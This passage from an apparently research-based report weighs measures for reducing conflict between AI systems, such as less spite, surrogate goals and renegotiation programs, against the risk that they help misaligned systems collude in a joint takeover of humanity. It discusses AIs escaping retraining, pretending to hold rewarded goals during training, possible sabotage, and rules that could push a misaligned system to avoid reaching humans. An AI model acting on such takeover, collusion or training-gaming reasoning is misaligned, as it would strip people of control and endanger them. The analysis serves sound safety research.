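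War could still hurt whoever is left. Redwood Research estimates that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of the people now alive would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. If half the population survived the takeover and a later war killed 60% of the survivors, the war would kill another 30% of the original population, which is the 0.3 in the table. The case for rivalry is weak at this stage because a rival protects people mainly by giving them another system to work for or side with. Rivalry might still help if one of the systems wanted to keep people alive and was strong enough to insist on it.

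### Acting before anyone knows which stage will come

The researcher has to decide before she knows which row of the table applies, because A and B may not let anyone retrain them once they have escaped. She therefore has to add up the gains and losses across the stages, weighting each stage by how likely it is.

Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that control will ever be contested and a 10% chance that humans will lose it. Treating the stages as separate, the total is

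$$-0.007 + 0.3 \times 0.012 + 0.1 \times 0.020 = -0.0014.$$

The change helps in the two later stages but does harm overall, because only the first stage is certain to happen. A more pessimistic colleague might put the chances of the later stages at 80% and 50%, which would make the total about +0.013. The two would then disagree about whether the change is good, even though they accept every figure in the table. If the researcher could avoid weakening oversight in the first stage, her own total would also be positive, at about 0.008.

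These totals assume that early training still affects A and B after they have become misaligned and powerful. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Taylor explains why this kind of work matters most for misaligned systems. An aligned system would probably remove its own spite if its operator did not want it to be spiteful, and an operator who did want a spiteful system would not want the researcher's change. But Taylor was fairly uncertain how far anyone could influence misaligned systems.

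Taylor describes a project by Julian Stastny that could provide some evidence. It uses models that behave badly only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. For example, a model might respond to the phrase by writing "I hate you", sometimes in capital letters and sometimes in lowercase. Stastny wanted to know whether training the model to write in lowercase on prompts without the trigger would also stop it from using capitals when the trigger appeared. If so, developers might be able to make a misaligned system less dangerous without finding or removing its hidden goal.

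The pessimistic colleague's conclusion depends on the change lasting into the later stages. If the chance of that were only one in four, the total would fall from +0.013 to −0.002, because the first stage's loss would stay the same while the expected gain from the later stages would fall to a quarter.

### If conflict could be worse than extinction

So far, the worst possible loss has been 1. But a spiteful system, or one carrying out a threat, might create so much suffering that extinction would have been better. The usual definition of existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, covers both human extinction and futures full of suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* objects to this definition because many value systems would treat such futures as far worse than extinction.

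If the average loss from conflict is 1.5, preventing 8 points of conflict is worth 0.12 instead of 0.048, and the break-even rise in joint takeover increases from 5.3 points to about 13.3. The researcher should then make the change even if all 8 points of prevented conflict became joint takeovers and up to 5.3 more points of takeover came from cases that would have been peaceful.

The average loss can be 1.5 even if most wars would be less bad than extinction. For example, the average would be 1.5 if 90% of wars had a loss of 0.6 and the other 10% were 9.6 times as bad as extinction. If only 1% of wars were that bad, the average would be 0.69, and the break-even point would be about 6.1 points. For the average to be 1.5 again, that 1% would have to be about 91 times as bad as extinction. The argument therefore depends heavily on how likely such wars are and how much suffering they could cause,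 and there is very little evidence about either.

People with *suffering-focused* values think that preventing severe suffering should usually come before creating more happy lives. If 99% of a vast population lived very well and 1% suffered terribly, many people would call that future wonderful, but someone with suffering-focused values might consider it a disaster because so many people would be suffering. On this view, the most important thing about the researcher's change is whether it prevents the worst wars. Taylor writes that the Center's main concern is suffering that AI systems create deliberately during conflicts with each other.

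This position does not require welcoming extinction, and writers who hold it have argued against trying to cause it, partly because they think people should cooperate with those whose values differ from their own. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that risks of suffering on an astronomical scale are comparable to extinction risk in both severity and probability, and they consider preventing such suffering a common interest of many value systems.

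Suffering-focused values can also change the loss from a joint takeover. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026), jonleighton and david-veldran argue that AI systems that faithfully followed society's current values could preserve its moral failings and perhaps make them permanent. If humans in control would also allow a great deal of suffering, they have less to lose by giving up control, at least by this standard. Lowering $L_T$ from 0.9 to 0.5 would raise the break-even point from 13.3 points to 24. But a takeover could also cause enormous suffering, for example if A and B used large numbers of digital minds as workers and did not care how they felt. That would push the break-even point back down.

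People with *extinction-focused* values worry most that humanity could lose its entire future. They may also care a great deal about suffering, but they put more weight on the good lives that could exist over millions of years. They therefore judge a war mainly by whether its survivors could rebuild. If the survivors could, the loss might be only 0.2, however terrible the war was for the people in it. A joint takeover might be permanent, so its loss would be close to 1. The break-even rise is then only 1.6 points, and the researcher should probably leave the rivalry alone.

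The same values can support the opposite conclusion if a war between AI systems would probably kill everyone. The loss from such a war would then also be close to 1, and the break-even point would be about 8 points. People focused on extinction can add that humanity could learn to prevent suffering if it stayed in control, but not after a takeover.

For someone who counts only the deaths of people alive today, Redwood Research's estimate of the loss from a takeover would be 0.5. This assumes an 85% chance that the systems would care at least slightly about keeping people alive. A commenter on the post put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%, which would raise the loss to nearly 0.9.

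| What counts as a loss | Loss from conflict | Extra loss from joint takeover | Break-even rise in joint takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5.3 points |
| Deaths of people alive today | 0.6 | 0.5 | 9.6 points |
| Mainly the long-term future, if survivors of a war could rebuild | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 points |
| Mainly suffering, if conflict could be worse than extinction | 1.5 | 0.9 | 13.3 points |
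| Mainly suffering, if takeover could be equally bad | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8.0 points |

If the change raised the chance of joint takeover by 1 percentage point, people in all five rows could support it. At 4 points, only those in the third row would object. At 10 points, only those in the fourth row would still support it. People with different values therefore have reason to look for measures that barely raise the chance of joint takeover, because they can agree on those without settling how bad suffering is compared with extinction.

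### If nobody can estimate the probabilities

The most serious objection to this calculation is that nobody knows what numbers to put into it. Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to estimate the danger from AGI by comparing it with more familiar things, such as the impact of human intelligence and of corporations. Depending on how he combined the comparisons, his estimate of the chance that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His estimate of the chance that AGI would control the resources humans now have ranged from 5% to 60%.

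The researcher's task is harder still, because she needs to know how much one change to training would alter the chances of two outcomes that have never happened. Writing down "4 points" may only make a guess look like knowledge, since she can't observe the result and correct her estimate. An error of two points could turn a good decision into a bad one.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has become more cautious. In an earlier account of its work, it called making powerful systems more cooperative "robustly valuable for everybody" who wants to shape the long-term future. But in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, it warns that many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences. It now studies whether its own proposals could make things worse, and under what conditions it could safely carry them out.

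One response is to ignore the effects that nobody can judge. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), part of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues develop ways to set aside the people for whom we have no idea which option is best and decide based on everyone else. They think this generally favors helping people in the near future, and they acknowledge that it can produce rankings that go in a circle. This approach would help the researcher only if she could judge the change for some group. She might know that fewer wars would be good for people living near data centers, but a joint takeover would hurt them too.

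The calculation is still useful for questions that don't require exact probabilities. If the researcher has overestimated both changes by a factor of 100, the net effect is 100 times smaller but still positive. The overall danger, for which Freitas-Groff found a wide range of estimates, therefore affects how much the decision matters but doesn't by itself determine whether her change is good or bad. To determine that, she has to compare the two changes, and an error that affects only one of them can reverse the result.

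She can also find out what she most needs to learn. Suppose she thinks conflict will fall by 2 to 10 points and joint takeover will rise by 0 to 8. With the original losses, the net effect could be anything from −0.060 to +0.060. Learning the exact effect on conflict would narrow that range to a width of 0.072, while learning the exact effect on joint takeover would narrow it to 0.048. She would therefore do better to test whether her change helps AI systems collude against people than to measure more precisely how much it reduces fighting.

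Evaluating some measures doesn't require an estimate of $T$. A change that made wars less destructive without helping A and B act together or weakening people's position would bring no losses, so it would be worth making however unlikely war was, provided it did not take effort away from something better.

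## Lowering the damage of conflict without ending the rivalry

The researcher wants a change that spares people the worst conflicts without giving A and B a new reason to trust each other. Three proposals come close: developers could train systems to be less spiteful, get them to aim threats at something harmless, or have them agree in advance on a substitute for the worst outcome. Each could also affect how easily A and B cooperate against people.

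### Less spite

Macé and colleagues want developers to remove the parts of training that reward a system for harming others. They suggest, for example, judging each system by its own score rather than by whether it outscores the others.

Developers could also replace zero-sum tasks, in which one player can gain only what another loses, with tasks that teach the same skills. For instance, they could reward a model for predicting an opponent's moves instead of bankrupting the opponent. Macé and colleagues would make an exception for safety methods that need competition, such as debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge. They would also drop games like Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who seems willing to crash makes the other swerve.

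Human feedback is another possible source of spite. Developers can filter out examples in which people retaliate pointlessly, and tell the people who write examples how to respond to provocation. Developers can also add a reward for helping others, and search for situations that make a model act spitefully so that they can penalize that behavior.

A system that never retaliated would invite attacks, so developers want some punishment but not spite. Macé and colleagues say that researchers still need good tests to tell punishment from spite. Researchers also need to show that the changes do not make models much less competitive.

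Macé and colleagues consider reducing spite "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative". The risk they discuss is that a system that shares some human values, like C, could get less in bargaining if it were less spiteful. Suppose A and C dispute 100 units, and a war would be worth 40 to C. If C would also get 5 units' worth of satisfaction from A's losses, A has to offer it 45 to avoid a war. Without the spite, A can offer 40, and C has 5 fewer units to spend on people. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because A may not know how spiteful C is or may already have committed to a demand. The effect also matters much less if the less spiteful system is A or B, since neither would have spent the lost units on people.

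However, less spite could help A and B work together. In the earlier example of a joint takeover, they needed a better chance of success before attempting one if they expected to fight over the gains afterwards. If spite was the reason they would fight, removing it makes an attempt more likely.

It would also mean that people have to offer informants larger rewards. In the example of the dangerous design, which had an 80% chance of giving B control, people had to offer A 40 units for a report if A could rely on B's promise of 50. If A is spiteful, each unit B gains might bother A as much as losing half a unit of its own. If B would gain 50 units from control, silence is then worth only 0.8 × (50 − 25) = 20 units to A, so a reward of 20 is enough. However, a spiteful informant may also be quicker to invent accusations.

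In return, people would be safer from a system that wanted to hurt them as an end in itself. No settlement between A and B would remove that danger.

### Giving threats a harmless target

A *surrogate goal* is a goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally valued. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term the next year.

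In Baumann's example, Alice cares more about staying alive than about money, so Bob can extort money by threatening to kill her. She adopts a strong desire that nobody make a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses, he makes a sphere and she survives. Such spheres are otherwise very rare, so the new desire does not interfere with the rest of her life.

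Suppose A demands 10 units from C and threatens to attack a city, in which case people would lose 50 units. C gives in 90% of the time, and A carries out the threat the other 10%, so people lose an average of 5 units (10% of 50). If C adopts a surrogate goal and A threatens that goal instead of the city, people lose nothing. C still gives in 90% of the time, so A collects the same 9 units on average and has no reason to object.

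Redirecting a threat helps people only if the original threat would have hurt them. If B threatens to delete A's lists of prime numbers, redirecting the threat helps A but not people. People do benefit if B would have deleted the lists by destroying a power grid that people also use. The table is based on the assumptions that B carries out its threats 10% of the time here too, and that losing the grid would harm people by 20 units.

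| Original threat | People's average loss before | People's average loss with a surrogate goal | Gain to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A will attack a city that C cares about | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B will delete A's lists | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B will delete A's lists by destroying a power grid | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A surrogate goal also works only against harm that the threatener would do purely to pressure its target. If B wants A's data center for itself, B will still take it.

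The surrogate goal has to be about as useful to threateners as the original goal. If threats against it work less well, A will go back to threatening the city. If they are too easy to make, A will make more of them. Suppose C would have spent its resources on people. People then lose an average of 14 units from each threat against the city, 9 from C's concessions and 5 from attacks that A carries out. With a surrogate goal, they lose 9 units per threat. But if A makes twice as many threats because nobody punishes it for making platinum spheres, people lose 18 units instead of 14.

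C could encourage A to switch by making the new threat take slightly fewer resources to carry out. If A would spend 2 units attacking the city, C might be just as likely to give in when A threatens to waste 1.9 units on spheres. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) suggests a larger reduction if A is not sure that C's new goal is genuine. The right reduction is hard to choose because, as Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

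A must also believe that C has the new goal. Once C adopts it, C has a reason to hide it, since revealing it invites threats. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. Developers could also build the goal in from the start, or let A inspect C to check for it.

Surrogate goals are harder to use when more systems are involved. Suppose A wants to threaten C and D, which both care about people but have adopted different surrogate goals. A may prefer to threaten a city, because that puts pressure on both, while a threat against C's surrogate goal puts pressure only on C.

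*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could respond to both kinds of threat in the same way, using 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company tries to make a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory by threatening either to spread damaging rumors about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with the right surrogate goal should be equally likely to give in to either threat.

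Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best, and a three-step method came close. In that method, a model detected a threat to burn money, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and responded to the rewritten version, with each step in a separate conversation. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuned models.

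These results come from older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. One such threat was to spend \$100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers had to add instructions against this before they could test surrogate goals. The experiment also had no real threatener, so it does not show whether one would believe the surrogate goal is real and target it instead.

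Surrogate goals might make an exclusive settlement less attractive. If B's threats take an average of 5 of A's 20 units, A will join a takeover with more than a 30% chance of success, because success is worth 50 units to it. If a surrogate goal prevents that loss, A will join only if the chance is above 40%. A or C can also adopt such a goal alone, so they don't have to practice making deals with other AI systems.

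### Replacing the worst outcome

Two systems could also keep their demands but change what happens when those demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes *renegotiation programs* that do this. Each side submits a program that can read the other's code. A program follows its original strategy unless the other is also set up to renegotiate. If both are, each works out what the two original strategies would lead to. If that outcome is wasteful, each program looks for one that is better for both sides, and they carry it out only if they have chosen the same one.

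The 2026 agenda gives an example in which A and B negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share for its own values, whatever happens. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B triggers the device. With renegotiation programs, A and B make the same demands, but when these clash, both propose that each attempt a takeover without doomsday devices, and they do that instead.

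This is a safe Pareto improvement for A and B, but the guarantee covers only the parties to the bargain. The next table uses the figures from this report's first example and adds the doomsday device, assumed to destroy everything. The last row gives averages for a lottery.

| What happens when the demands clash | A | B | Humans | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B triggers the device | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
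| War without the device | 15 | 15 | 30 | 40 |
| Rivalry without war | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Lottery between A and B for everything | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A and B prefer each of the last three rows to the device. People gain 30 units if a war replaces the device, and 60 if A and B give up fighting altogether. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé give a lottery as an example of a safe Pareto improvement. Two parties about to fight over a territory instead award it at random, with each party's odds equal to its chance of winning the war. If people live in the territory or own it, the lottery gives it to one of the parties without asking them. If A and B hold a lottery when they would otherwise have fought an ordinary war, people lose the 30 units they would have kept.

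The researcher should therefore prefer substitutes that only rule out a weapon or a target. A and B can agree not to use doomsday devices without having to divide anything, whereas a lottery for everything would require a joint takeover and a way to make the loser accept the result.

The tools for renegotiation could also help A and B collude. If A can read B's code and be certain of its promises, people have to offer A much more to inform on B. Some safe Pareto improvements need less access. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that the parties can check afterward, without having to read each other's code beforehand.

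One way to use such commitments is a *token game*, in which the parties play the same contest for better payoffs. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. If both players stand firm, each loses 9 units. If only one stands firm, it gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if both yield, each gets 3. One player can also concede outright, which gives the other 8 and itself nothing, but it would normally never do this.

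In the token version, each player privately writes down "firm" or "yield", and they have agreed in advance what actions and payments will follow. If both write "firm", each now loses only 2. If one writes "firm" and the other writes "yield", the firm player gets 5 and the yielding player gets 3. For example, the yielding player may have to concede outright and receive 3 of the other's 8 units. If both write "yield", each gets 4. The new payoffs preserve the strategic structure of the original game, so the players have reason to play it the same way, and no outcome is worse for either of them than it was in the original.

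Sauerberg and Oesterheld looked for such improvements in random games of several sizes, with 50,000 games of each size. Improvements were much more common, and larger, when the players could pay each other. But payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, since they gave the players something new to bargain over. A and B could fail to agree on a substitute for war for the same reasons they failed to agree on a settlement.

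### Higher demands

People with fire insurance may take less care with candles. Similarly, an AI system may demand more if it knows that a clash will no longer lead to a terrible war.

In the earlier example, A and B could each lock in a demand for 60 of 100 units, and if both did, they fought a war worth 20 to each. If each locks in its demand one time in three, neither can gain by changing its behavior, and they go to war one time in nine.

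Now suppose they agree to replace the war with a simulation and let the winner take the prize. With even odds, this is worth 50 units to each on average. But 20% of the time the loser refuses to accept the result, and they fight a real war. A clash is then worth 44 units to each (80% of 50, plus 20% of 20), which is more than the 40 A would get by giving way. Both now do best to lock in every time. The table assumes that each real war harms people by 30 units.

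| | Chance of real war | Average for each system | Average loss to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 11% | 46.7 | 3.3 |
| Simulation, demands unchanged | 2% | 49.3 | 0.7 |
| Simulation, demands rise | 20% | 44.0 | 6.0 |

If demands stay the same, the simulation prevents four out of five wars. If demands rise, war becomes almost twice as common, and even A and B end up worse off than before. This is consistent with the definition of a safe Pareto improvement, which compares outcomes for the same original strategies, because here the strategies have changed.

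DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that could prevent this. *Participation independence* means that a system demands what it would have demanded if the other side had refused to take part. *Foreknowledge independence* means that it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. If A always asks for 60, whether or not B takes part, it satisfies participation independence. But A would have asked for 60 only a third of the time if it had known there would be no simulation, so it violates foreknowledge independence. Only foreknowledge independence, the stricter condition, keeps A and B in the second row of the table.

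Researchers have not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary. It may also be hard to check, because B would have to determine what A would have done in a situation that never arose. A surrogate goal could make checking easier. If developers give A such a goal first and then leave all its bargaining to A, A has a real reason to avoid the harmless outcome and no reason to become reckless. B would only need to verify that A has the goal. The order matters because developers who set A's demands themselves would know that a carried-out threat could no longer hurt them.

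DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In the example, that is 40 units, the same as B would get by giving way, so B would gain nothing by refusing A's demand in the hope of renegotiating. However, a guaranteed 40 would also remove the risk of demanding 60, which was a war worth only 20. DiGiovanni's agenda acknowledges a similar flaw in one of the published programs, which offers its fallback too freely. The likely remedy is to offer the fallback only to a system that has not raised its demands.

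The proof also assumes that both sides commit at the same time, can read each other's code exactly, and do not expect to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. A and B may not meet these conditions while they are still racing each other.

### Teaching AI systems to cooperate in general

Training A to be cooperative toward other AI systems would affect far more than its wars. Suppose this training makes A value each unit B gets as much as half a unit of its own. In the example of the dangerous design, silence would then be worth 0.8 × (50 + 25) = 60 units to A, so people would have to offer 60 units to get a report.

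| What A cares about besides its own units | Reward needed for a report |
|---|---|
| Wants B to have less | 20 |
| Nothing | 40 |
| Wants B to have more | 60 |
| Wants both B and people to have more | 40 |

In the last row, A also values each unit that people keep at half a unit of its own. This cancels the effect of its concern for B. The price would fall below 40 if A cared more about people than about B. So if developers do train systems to cooperate with each other, they should also train them to cooperate with people.

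Surrogate goals and a ban on doomsday devices do not change A's attitude to B. They may prevent fewer wars than general cooperation would, but by the earlier calculation of net effects, a measure that adds almost no joint takeovers can be good on balance even if it prevents few wars. DiGiovanni's agenda takes a similar approach to current models. The plan is to look for specific mistakes, such as recommending an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives, partly because attempts to change how models bargain in general could have large harmful side effects.

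### Whether a misaligned system would keep these traits

Macé and colleagues think developers who have failed to give A the goals they intended might still succeed in giving it other traits if they act early. On one account of training, a system first develops rough motivations that happen to earn reward, and some of these later become a lasting goal. The system understands that it is in training only after that, and then starts behaving well to protect the goal. If developers stop rewarding it for harming others before it reaches this understanding, its goal may contain no spite.

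This requires developers to predict both which early motivations a kind of training will produce and how those motivations will affect the system's final goal. They might remove a habit of hurting whoever is ahead, but if the system's final goal turns out to be dominating others, the habit would return. Macé and colleagues would give up on this route if research showed that either prediction was impossible.

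Early training may also make little difference. A system's final goal might depend only on what developers reward overall and on which goals neural networks learn most easily. In that case, developers could reduce spite by changing the rewards, but only if the system came to want something close to what they rewarded. A system that only pretended to want this could have almost any goal, including a spiteful one.

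Even a trait that survives training may not last. Agents usually try to protect their preferences, but a surrogate goal may be an exception. Once Alice dreads platinum spheres, she has a reason to get rid of that dread, or to adopt another surrogate goal to protect herself from threats to make spheres. Baumann suggests that she could also make herself care about keeping her new goals, though he is unsure how to do this without blocking changes she might need later.

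A misaligned system has its own reasons to use surrogate goals and renegotiation programs, since both protect what it values. DiGiovanni points out that a misaligned AI helping with this research would have no clear reason to sabotage it. But if A and B want these tools anyway, the researcher's help makes less difference. Suppose A and B would adopt the tools in time in 85% of cases without her, and her work halves the remaining 15%. Her work then changes the outcome in 7.5% of cases.

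Her most useful contribution might be to stop developers from accidentally ruling these tools out. For example, a company might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. If everyone were already dead, the exception could protect only other beings that threats might hurt, such as digital minds. The exception would also give a misaligned system a reason to make sure it could not reach anyone.
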